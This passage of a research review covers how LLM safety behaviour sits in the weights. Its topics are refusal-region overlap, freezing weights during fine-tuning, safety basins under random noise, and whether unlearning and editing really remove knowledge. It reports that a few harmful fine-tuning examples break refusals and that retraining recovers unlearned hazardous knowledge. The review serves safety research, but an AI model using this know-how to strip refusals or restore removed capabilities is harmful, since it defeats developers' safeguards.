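The low overlaps seem to conflict with the transfer between types of harm in the pruning experiments, but one reason for the difference is that the two studies targeted different abilities. Li and colleagues' SNIP experiments scored weights on refusals, while Orgad and colleagues looked for weights used to write harmful answers. These two sets of weights are largely separate, so low overlap among refusal weights is poor evidence about whether the weights for harmful answers also vary between datasets.

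The sets that Orgad and colleagues found for different harms did share many weights. In all three models, harmful categories overlapped more with each other than with trivia questions, where the overlap was close to zero. The size of a weight also affects its score for trivia, so this comparison controls for weight size, which Li and colleagues' comparison does not. However, Orgad and colleagues compared only two sets at a time and took all the harmful requests from one collection, which makes a high overlap easier to get than with ten datasets from two sources.

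Even regions that don't overlap can have the same effect. Suppose a signal has to pass through neuron A and then neuron B before a model can write a harmful answer. A search with one dataset finds A, and a search with another finds B. The IoU is zero, but removing either neuron blocks every harmful answer. Transfer between types of harm is thus good evidence for a shared mechanism, but it can occur even when different datasets identify different weights.

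Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two different sets of weights. The sets had similar effects on behaviour and overlapped by 0.02%. One set was about 2,600 times as large as the other, so their intersection over union (IoU) would be about 0.04% even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. If the reported figure is an IoU, about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger, and the two are much less separate than they appear.

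### Exchanging the regions

Low overlap could mean that refusal has no fixed region, that the search is noisy, or that several sets of weights can each produce refusal. Li and colleagues mention similar possibilities, including a region without sharp boundaries and neurons that take over when others are frozen. They leave how overlap relates to safety for future work.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing the region found with each dataset on requests from both. They would divide the two regions into the weights they share and two remainders of equal size, remove these parts separately and in combination, and count refusals. As controls, they would remove random sets of weights of matching sizes and weights chosen using harmless text. They would also have to test the model's ordinary abilities, to rule out that it stopped refusing only because it could no longer write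 coherently.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Removing the core ends refusals, and the remainders have little effect | One region, plus noise at its edge |
| Removing either remainder ends refusals on both datasets | Different parts of one mechanism |
| Neither remainder matters alone, but removing both ends refusals | Alternative routes that back each other up |
| Each remainder affects only requests like those used to find it | Separate mechanisms for different requests |
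| No part has more effect than the controls | The search did not find a safety region |

Orgad and colleagues' controls come close to this test for harmful answers. The next-ranked weights mattered less than the original set but more than random ones. This fits a mechanism whose weights gradually decline in importance better than it fits several equally good sets of weights. For refusal, the alternative routes in the third row would be the worst result for a developer who plans to freeze a region, because later training could still change any route the search had missed.

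## What happens to safety when the weights are frozen or moved

A developer who has identified the weights behind a model's refusals can freeze them, so that later fine-tuning changes only the others. Researchers have tried this with mixed results. Others have added random noise to all of a trained model's weights to see which behaviours appear in models with similar weights.

### Freezing the weights with the highest safety scores

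Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless. To test whether freezing weights prevents this in Llama-2-7B-chat, Wei and colleagues scored the weights by their importance for refusals, froze the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. They then gave the model 100 harmful requests and counted each answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure. The table gives the failure rates.

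| Training examples | Nothing frozen | 9.61% frozen | 19.22% frozen | 28.83% frozen | 48.05% frozen | 67.27% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

With 100 training examples, freezing two thirds of the model lowered the failure rate only from 0.94 to 0.89. Freezing made a large difference only with 10 examples, and even then it may not matter much which weights were frozen, because training fewer weights on so little data probably changes a model less. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights would test this.

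Freezing 9.61% of the weights gave the most informative result for localization. Wei and colleagues had earlier ended most refusals by removing about 3% of the weights, and the top 9.61% by safety score probably includes nearly all of those. Refusal in the original model depended on these weights, but freezing them did almost nothing to preserve it.

### How a frozen weight stops mattering

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways through the unfrozen weights that bypass the original safety mechanism. They take the idea from earlier work by Lee and colleagues (2024) on training models to avoid toxic language. According to *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), that training left many of the weights of toxicity-related neurons largely unchanged and mainly suppressed the neurons' activations. Fine-tuning could likewise leave the refusal weights intact but unused.

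Fine-tuning could also produce these results without creating a new pathway. Suppose a refusal signal passes through three weights in sequence, giving a harmful request a refusal score of p × a × q, and the model refuses when the score is above 4. With p = 1, a = 6 and q = 1, the score is 6. If a developer freezes a and fine-tuning lowers p and q to 0.7, the score falls to 2.94 and the model answers. The signal still passes through the same weights, but the free weights on either side of a have weakened it. In the network (a + b)x, by contrast, the free weight b cancels the contribution of a.

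Activation patching could help tell these cases apart. If we restore the input that the frozen weight a received before fine-tuning, the score becomes 1 × 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 and the model refuses again. In the (a + b)x network, the input to a never changed, so restoring it would not change the score.

The frozen weights may also have been poorly chosen. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* reports that neurons chosen by Wei and colleagues' method were not effective in the paper's causal test. It also reports that safety and helpfulness neurons overlap heavily, which would make it hard to freeze one group without restricting the other.

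### Freezing whole layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the SafeLayer method, reports better results from freezing the middle layers that the method picks out and fine-tuning the others. According to Baek's slides on the paper, models with frozen safety layers gave fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned ones in tests in four fine-tuning settings.

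This doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues, because the two experiments froze different things. Wei and colleagues froze the top weights within each row of a weight matrix, so even at the highest setting every row kept some free weights, and fine-tuning could alter every neuron. A fully frozen layer keeps computing the same function of its input. Fine-tuning can still change that input or how later layers use the output, as p and q did in the example, but such changes may do little to reduce the loss in ordinary training.

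The standards of success also differ, because it is easier to get a lower rate of harmful answers than after full fine-tuning than to keep the rate as low as the original model's. Li and colleagues could not find a stable boundary for the safety layers, so the benefit may come from freezing a large block in the middle of the network rather than exactly the right block. Freezing random blocks of the same size would be a useful control here too.

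*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) reviews several freezing methods and judges them effective at maintaining baseline safety, but objects that the more of the network a developer freezes, the less well the model can adapt to new tasks. It proposes filtering the training data instead.

### Strengthening refusals beforehand

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the neuron search that Li and colleagues later tested as SafeNeuron. Zhao's team suspected that ordinary training damages refusals by changing neurons that serve both safety and general language processing. To protect refusals, they trained them into only those safety neurons that were not also important for ordinary text. They then trained the model on maths problems without freezing anything.

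| Stage | Harmful score, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful score, Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 36 |
| After maths training, no preparation | 41 | 79 |
| After maths training, all safety neurons strengthened first | 38 | 72 |
| After maths training, only non-overlapping safety neurons strengthened first | 26 | 41 |

The harmful score is the percentage of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded. Strengthening only the non-overlapping neurons worked much better than strengthening all of them, which supports the idea that overlap is part of the problem. Maths accuracy was barely lower (26.2% instead of 26.5% for Llama, and 63.2% instead of 63.4% for Mistral). Still, about a quarter of the attacks on Llama succeeded after training on nothing but maths. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model having too few non-overlapping safety neurons for complete protection.

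They also locate safety in different parts of the network than *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* does. In Llama 2, refusals almost completely broke down when they disabled the safety neurons in the first 10 layers, and 77% of the safety neurons were in the attention modules. A developer relying on these findings would protect different weights than one who froze a block of middle layers.

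### Restoring weights after training

A developer can also let fine-tuning change the safety weights and restore them afterwards. *NLSR* (2025) amplifies the safety of a reference model, then uses that model's neurons to replace only the safety neurons that fine-tuning changed most. The method needs no further training, and the paper reports large improvements in safety with little loss of accuracy on the new task.

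Restoring a weight can work when freezing it fails. Suppose the network (a + b)x starts with a = b = 3, so it computes 6x, and someone trains it towards 2x.

| Treatment of a | Final setting (a, b) | Function |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | (1, 1) | 2x |
| Freeze a at 3 during training | (3, −1) | 2x |
| Restore a to 3 after training | (3, 1) | 4x |

While a is frozen, training keeps changing b until b has made up the whole difference. If a is free, the two weights share the change equally, so b moves only half as far, and restoring a afterwards brings back half of what the network lost. So a successful transplant is not evidence that freezing the same neurons would have worked. Restoration also requires the developer to control the model after fine-tuning, and the developer loses that control once anyone can download the weights.

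Safety neurons identified in a base model can still be trained to add refusals after the model has been fine-tuned. Behrouzi and colleagues (2026) found groups of safety neurons in base models, then trained only those neurons in ten fine-tuned variants and froze everything else. The average success rate of attacks fell from 53.8% to 0.8%.

This is less reassuring for anyone who wants to keep refusals from being removed. The method trains less than 1/5,800 as many parameters as full fine-tuning, so a tiny part of a network can change refusal dramatically. When Wei and colleagues froze two thirds of Llama 2, they left roughly 1,900 times that share free to change. Most of those free weights were probably less able to affect refusal, but there were a great many of them.

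### Neural thickets

How much a model's behaviour can change also depends on which functions lie near its current weights. Gan and Isola measured this for useful abilities with a quantity they call solution density:

δ(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

Here θ is the model's weights, s is its score on a task, and ε is random noise, drawn separately for each weight from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005. The margin m is the smallest improvement that counts. If 30 out of 1,000 noisy copies beat the original by at least 5 percentage points, the density for that margin is 3%.

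In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with size at several margins. Gan and Isola also tested 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including maths, programming and chemistry. They ranked the copies on each task and subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1. The result is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated on average. This measure of diversity also rose with size, so larger models have more neighbours that improve on a given task, and those neighbours are more specialised. Gan and Isola call such a neighbourhood a thicket.

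They reproduced the effect in small networks that predict how a curve continues. After training on many kinds of curve, random noise produced varied predictions, and some fitted a new straight line better than the original network's did. Noise barely changed the shape of an untrained network's predictions. A network trained only on straight lines was already so accurate that noise could not improve it. This suggests that thickets come from the variety of the training data, although the networks were far simpler than language models.

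Gan and Isola also turned the finding into a training method. They make up to 5,000 noisy copies, keep the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and take a majority vote among their answers. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods with the same amount of training computation.

### The same gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains but found that the gains did not depend on nearby weights. They first added noise to only one layer at a time, which produced much of the improvement. They then froze the whole model and added random numbers to its output scores.

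In these experiments, the model always chooses the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word). If two tokens score 2.0 and 1.9, adding −0.1 to the first and 0.2 to the second changes the choice. Dufour and colleagues drew one random number for each token in the vocabulary and added the same numbers to the scores at every step and for every question. Each set of numbers acts like a slightly different model. They kept the 50 best sets and took a vote, as Gan and Isola had done with noisy weights.

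The table gives the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, a test of mathematical problem solving.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model, one answer | 63.3% |
| Noisy weights, best 50 of 1,000 | 74.7% |
| Noisy weights, best 50 of 5,000 | 80.7% |
| Unchanged model, vote among randomly sampled answers | 77.7% |
| Noisy output scores, best 50 of 1,000 | 81.3% |

With 5,000 candidates for each method, noisy weights and noisy outputs were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Noisy outputs did better in three and worse in three. In strong models, most of the gain seems to come from voting among varied answers, while weaker models also benefit from selecting the best candidates. The gains are therefore not evidence that random noise finds weights with a new skill.

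Some gains in accuracy were not improvements in skill. On a chemistry task, noisy outputs raised OLMo's accuracy from 28.6% to 42.7%, partly because the model chose the most common class of reaction more often. When every class counted equally, accuracy was 26.7% with noisy outputs and 29.7% with noisy weights.

The reply is less decisive about solution density, which is measured on single noisy copies rather than votes. Dufour and colleagues argue that small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting the output scores in proportion to the size of the change. In OLMo, this approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the chosen token when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, where the approximation may well miss much of the noise's effect, although they used different models. Dufour and colleagues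 also do not rule out useful structure near the original weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, while the highest densities were in larger ones. Density did rise with model size, but it is unclear how much of the rise reflects better reasoning.

Gröger and colleagues offer another explanation, based on their finding that adding one fixed vector per layer can bring out abilities a model already has. They measured how precise these vectors must be for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language. A typical vector kept at least half its effect when they scaled it to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its trained length, or rotated it by up to 50 degrees. They describe the vectors that still work as a region, which is wider for some behaviours than others.

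Random noise in the weights should bring out a behaviour more often if its region is wide. A random search tested this by making 300 noisy copies of the model for each behaviour at several noise levels, keeping the best 20 and testing those on new inputs. It found a lasting improvement for none of the behaviours in the narrowest quarter of regions and for 17% in the widest quarter. In the eight models where it found any improvement, region size correlated with success at 0.43. Width therefore seems to matter, but the search usually failed even when the region was wide.

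The two explanations are compatible, since fixed changes to the output scores and fixed vectors inside the network both stay the same for every input. In both cases, the model already had the ability. If the same is true of harmful behaviour, how often noise produces it should depend on the width of its region, and researchers would have to measure that width separately.

### Safety basins

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how random noise in the weights affects refusals. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew a random direction in weight space and scaled it so that, in each layer, a distance of 1 was as large as the layer's own weights. They then moved each model along this direction in small steps and gave it 80 harmful requests at each step.

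All four models kept refusing near the original weights, but refusals collapsed abruptly beyond a certain distance. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines it as the set of weight changes along two random directions, up to a chosen distance, that keep the attack success rate below a threshold.

The collapse could have been an artefact of counting refusal phrases, because a model that produces gibberish doesn't produce those phrases either. Peng and colleagues report that the models still wrote fluently when the attack success rate was high, which makes this less likely. A sharp edge could also come from a mechanism that weakens gradually. For example, if noise steadily lowers a refusal score from 6 and the model refuses only when the score is above 4, its behaviour changes abruptly when the score reaches 4.

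The density of *unsafe* models was close to zero within these basins. Within a certain distance, random noise does not readily produce unsafe models, though Thickets could have suggested that it would produce these too.

The basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. Peng and colleagues summarise a basin with a score called VISAGE, which is 100 minus the attack success rate, averaged over random moves of up to half the size of the weights. Removing the system prompt lowered the score of an early Mistral model from 74.11 to 20.78, even though its weights were unchanged.

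Another limitation is that the score's formula, as written, leaves out every point where all attacks succeed. A basin with no successful attacks inside and no refusals outside would score 100 however narrow it was. VISAGE therefore mostly measures safety inside the basin, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge when they call it an average depth.

Noise can also make a model safer against a particular attack. Four of six jailbreak prompts designed for Llama 2 worked on the original model, but some versions with slightly altered weights resisted them much better. The prompts probably exploit details of the weights that noise disturbs. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could design prompts that work on several noisy versions at once.

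They also thought the basin shape was unique to safety, because accuracy on maths, history and policy questions declined gradually as they added noise. *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, a later conference paper from 2026, found basins for general abilities as well, and for maths and coding after fine-tuning. It also reports that larger models tolerate more random noise. Performance hardly changes inside a basin, so random noise that leaves refusals intact may be too weak to affect much else.

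### Random and trained directions

Resistance to random noise is poor evidence of resistance to fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned two of their models on small numbers of harmful examples and measured the attack success rate on 520 requests.

| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE score before fine-tuning | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| Attack success, original model | 0.2% | 2.5% |
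| After 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| After 50 harmful examples | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| After 100 harmful examples | 95.4% | 96.7% |

Peng and colleagues see the score as a useful predictor because Llama 2 had the higher score and remained slightly safer. A comparison of only two models is weak support for this. More importantly, ten examples were enough to break the safety of both models.

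The geometry of weight space explains how a model can withstand random noise and still be this fragile. Suppose a model with 7 billion weights stops refusing once it has moved a distance of 1 in one particular direction. A random move of length 1 is spread over 7 billion dimensions, so it typically goes only about 1/84,000 as far in that direction (84,000 is roughly the square root of 7 billion). It would have to be about 84,000 times as long to have the same effect. Real models surely have many directions that weaken refusals, so noise does damage much sooner than this. But fine-tuning uses the slope of the loss to calculate which way to move, so it doesn't have to find a harmful direction by chance.

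Peng and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to plot the path of fine-tuning, which did not show up on their original maps because it was nearly perpendicular to any random direction. They instead plotted it along the line between the original and fine-tuned weights. Along this line, each round of harmful training moved the model further from its starting point until it left the basin. The basin's edge may be much closer in this direction than in a random one.

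They conclude that a model remains safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it within the basin. This is nearly true by definition, since the basin consists of the settings at which the model is safe. The conclusion is useful only if there is a way to keep the model there. One way was to add 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, which kept the attack success rate below 2% in both models, but this works only if whoever does the fine-tuning cooperates.

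*Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning should preserve a model's abilities if it stays within the basin. But the paper also found that the landscape was consistently sharp along the worst directions it could find. Random samples will almost never include these directions, so even a very thorough noise test can't replace a fine-tuning test.

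*AsFT* subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version and calls the difference the alignment direction. Moving the weights along this direction preserved safety, while moving them perpendicular to it was strongly associated with harmful updates and quickly made the model less safe. *AsFT* therefore describes the safety basin as narrow and tries to keep fine-tuning close to the alignment direction.

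This can't be true of perpendicular directions in general. Almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that models remained safe for some distance along random directions. The harmful moves must be a small minority of the perpendicular ones, although fine-tuning may easily produce them. A method that discourages all perpendicular movement would therefore block many harmless changes to stop a few dangerous ones. Filtering out the main directions of the alignment change had a similar drawback in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments.

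## Unlearning and editing guided by localization

Developers freeze weights to keep something a model already does. To remove something instead, such as a private address or knowledge about weapons, they can use unlearning, which is further training meant to erase it. Model editing is similar but replaces one fact with another. In many methods, developers first look for the weights that store the knowledge and then change only those, hoping to leave everything else intact. Facts are easier to study than refusals because researchers can invent facts and choose which weights will store them.

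### Tracing a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model shows where to edit it. The study located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Causal tracing saves the activations from this run, then repeats the run with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001. A third run keeps the noise but restores the saved activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers at one position in the text. If the probability rises again, those activations carried information about the answer.

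The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They then edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes one matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They tried each edit at nine different layers and scored it by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

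An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

Edits did not work reliably better at the layers where tracing found the fact. In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

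That comparison puts tracing at a slight disadvantage, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was very little variance to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing the original fact or strengthening it. Across all these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

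### Where information passes and where a change can override it

This is possible because all layers add to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 10 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle" and no other layer affects the score of any city. Tracing would correctly identify layer 10 as the source of the answer. An editor could make the model answer "Paris" either by changing layer 10 or by making layer 15 add 9 to the score for "Paris". After the second edit, layer 10 still adds 4 to the score for "Seattle", so undoing the change to layer 15 would bring the old answer back.

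Hase and colleagues propose much the same explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising, since later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones, and they leave it as a hypothesis. Researchers often try to confirm a location by editing it and checking whether the behaviour changes. If Hase and colleagues are right, such a change is weak evidence, because the same edit might have worked in many other places.

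### Editing where the model looks facts up

Causal tracing may also have been the wrong kind of localization. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) builds on earlier evidence that models recall a fact in two stages. Some MLP layers look up information about the subject and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract the relevant part and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing measures only the effect on the final answer, so Guo and colleagues suspected that it favours the extraction stage and that edits guided by it leave the lookup untouched.

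They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with facts about athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained a linear probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned parts of the model chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen parts and the whole model.

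Editing the lookup layers was clearly better on this task. When the researchers turned the questions into multiple choice, models edited in those layers gave the new answer over 40% more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. The retraining recovered about 20% of the old knowledge after lookup edits and as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. In the models edited using causal tracing, probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly.

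The result on retraining comes from a single task. When Guo and colleagues instead changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, for example, retraining easily restored the knowledge regardless of where they had made the edit, because a model that relearns the right answer for some of the players can infer it for the rest. On a more general set of facts, retraining restored almost nothing regardless of where they had edited, although lookup edits still held up best when the questions were reworded. They also trained their models to give a wrong answer, so the low recovery after lookup edits may partly reflect how well the models had learned that answer.

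### Whether unlearning needs the right weights

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, compared unlearning in localized weights with unlearning in randomly chosen weights. They made two models forget a tenth of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They used three published localization methods to select 10% of the MLP neurons each, and trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons. The scores in the table summarise the trade-off between forgetting the chosen facts and keeping the others, and higher is better.

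| How the neurons were chosen | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random neurons did best in both models. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. With Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, choosing weights at random beat seven of nine other methods.

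The methods might have picked the wrong neurons, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew which neurons held the facts to be unlearned. They trained a model on the facts it should keep, then taught it the remaining facts by changing only a random 10% of neurons. Finally, they unlearned those facts by training either the same neurons or a different random 10%. They made 16 comparisons, covering four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, and found no statistically significant differences (the smallest p-value was 0.31). With one common method, negative preference optimization (NPO), the Llama model scored 0.619 with the correct neurons and 0.625 with the others. With five runs per condition, the researchers could have missed a small advantage, but probably not a large one.

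Changing weights that don't store a fact can still stop a model from giving it, by cancelling the stored fact's effect, as b cancels a in the network (a + b)x when a is frozen. Lee and colleagues' scores depend on what the models output, so they cannot distinguish cancelling a fact from removing it. Their experiment is strong evidence that changing many different sets of weights can stop a model from giving an answer, but it doesn't show whether the stored knowledge is gone.

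Qian and colleagues also put invented facts into known weights in Qwen2.5-7B. A localization score identified the right weights almost perfectly (0.98, where 0.5 is chance), but the weights that stored a fact were the better ones to train for unlearning in only 17 of 36 cases. The main reason is that training a LoRA update worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, so the experiment is better evidence about LoRA as a tool for unlearning than about location. Another result is more relevant to localization. When they chose the most useful weights separately for NPO and for a simplified version of it, the two sets had an IoU of only about 0.14, so the best weights to change depend on the method as well as on the knowledge.

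### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A relearning test briefly retrains an unlearned model and checks whether the lost knowledge returns. If the retraining data contain the lost facts, the model may simply be learning them again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem by making a model unlearn facts that are unrelated to each other, such as the dates of events, then retraining it on some of them and testing it on the others. Knowing when one event happened is little help in dating another, so if the model recovers the dates it wasn't retrained on, the information must still have been in the weights.

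A small example shows what the test can detect. A network stores two facts, the numbers 5 and 8, and multiplies each by a switch, a weight that is normally 1. We make the network output zero for both facts in one of three ways, then retrain it by gradient descent on the first fact only.

| How the network unlearned | Outputs after unlearning | Outputs after retraining on fact 1 | Is the 8 still stored? |
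|---|---|---|---|
| Set a switch shared by both facts to 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 7.85 | Yes |
| Set both stored numbers to 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 0 | No |
| Set a separate switch for each fact to 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 0 | Yes |

In the first row, retraining turns the shared switch back on, and the second fact returns even though the network wasn't retrained on it. The last row shows the test's main weakness, which Deeb and Roger acknowledge. If unlearning hides each fact separately, retraining on some leaves the others hidden, and the result looks the same as real removal.

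They mainly tested Llama 3 8B on dates of historical events, general exam questions and WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. For each, they used 628 questions for retraining and another 157 for testing. They tried three unlearning methods: raising the loss on the chosen facts, training on incorrect answers, and RMU, which disturbs the model's activations on harmful text. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method on all three kinds of knowledge, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. On the historical dates, retraining brought the knowledge back even after unlearning strong enough to ruin the model's other abilities.

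The results were different for invented birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again mostly hid the facts, but with the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%. That is close to the 31.2% that a model reached after the same retraining without ever having seen the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easy to reverse. If so, experiments on invented facts, including those of Lee and colleagues, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pre-training.

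### Recent results on resistance to relearning

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) combined known locations with a relearning test. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own random 5% of the weights. The researchers then tried to make the models forget three of the groups, and measured how well each unlearning method picked out the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which both localize knowledge before changing it, scored 0.50. SimNPO, which can change any weight, suppressed the facts very well but scored about 0.515.

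The researchers compared these methods with an informed method, for which they specified exactly which weights to change. They then fine-tuned each model on other people's details and asked it 200 times for each forgotten person's details. The informed method leaked the fewest email addresses and tied with SimNPO on phone and driver's licence numbers. But SimNPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 25 to 31 points, while the informed method never lowered it by more than 1.5.

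This is the best evidence that the right location helps, because the tests covered hidden knowledge as well as outputs. However, the informed method also used a different training objective from SimNPO. Running the same objective on an equal number of random weights, as Lee and colleagues did, would show how much of the benefit comes from location.

SimNPO's losses on MMLU also show why a low recovery rate can mislead. A model may fail to relearn because unlearning has broken it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) distinguishes broken models from others by measuring how much a model has changed internally, both on the forgotten subject and in general. Among versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned WMDP, those that changed a lot on the subject and little elsewhere seemed to have unlearned it most precisely. But modest retraining raised their accuracy on the forgotten questions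 by 27 percentage points after RMU and 30 after a variant of RMU.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) sorts the outcomes of unlearning by whether other abilities are damaged and whether retraining reverses the effect. In one experiment, Yi-6B unlearned a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. One method lowered its accuracy on this text from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the settings, and one round of retraining brought it back to about 77%. The retraining used the forgotten text, so some of the recovery could be new learning, but comparisons of the model's activations showed that its internal representations had stayed largely intact. When the researchers made a model unlearn many things in succession, it sometimes permanently lost abilities, including ones they wanted to keep. They found only one case in which the forgetting was targeted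 and seemed irreversible.

Some newer methods do make relearning harder. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) directs unlearning at the minor components of a model's representations, the directions in which activations vary least. Among models that had forgotten equally well before the attack, those trained with this method consistently recovered less after retraining of the kind Deeb and Roger used. The comparison is fair, but it shows an improvement over another method rather than complete removal of the knowledge.

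*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) aims to slow relearning and proves that the delay has an upper limit, which depends partly on how uneven the loss's curvature is around the unlearned weights. The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction and so has a single lowest point. Networks with degenerate weights break this assumption, so the limit may not hold for them. Delaying relearning is also weaker than removing the knowledge, since an attacker can train for longer or choose better settings. Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge from a model specifically protected against fine-tuning after searching more widely for good training settings.

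### Why the knowledge comes back

One explanation is redundancy, in which unlearning may remove one copy of a fact while another survives, much as backup heads survive the removal of the heads that normally copy a name. But if the second copy had already been working, the model would have kept answering correctly, so that copy would have to be dormant or blocked. Recovery also doesn't require a copy in a distant part of the network. In the models that Boglioni and colleagues built, each person's details were stored in one known set of weights, and the models still leaked them after unlearning. There could still be several copies within that set, which contained 5% of the weights that the researchers allowed to store facts.

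The second explanation is suppression, in which the fact remains stored but later parts of the network no longer turn it into an answer. Deeb and Roger showed that this can happen. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze that half, so the stored information couldn't change, and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. Deeb and Roger designed the experiment to hide the facts this way, so it doesn't prove that ordinary unlearning does the same. But the probes of Guo and colleagues and the intact representations that Xu and colleagues found suggest that it often does. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) also found that training only the last two layers was a poor way to unlearn,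 even though the loss was very sensitive to their weights.

A third possibility is that unlearning changes the weights only slightly, so settings that give the old answers remain close by. Many different weight settings can produce forgetting. In an image classifier, *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that all the models along one stretch of a curved path through weight space had forgotten the chosen images. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that similar smooth paths connect many unlearned models, but most of these models seem to work differently from one retrained without the data.

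Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argued that unlearned knowledge is harder to recover the further the model has moved from its original weights. Distance does seem to matter, but not by itself, because random damage also moves a model a long way, as *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) points out. That paper finds that resistance to recovery depends more reliably on whether the change is concentrated in weights that matter for the forgotten knowledge and avoids those that matter for everything else. This gives some support to localized unlearning, provided that the method finds the right weights.

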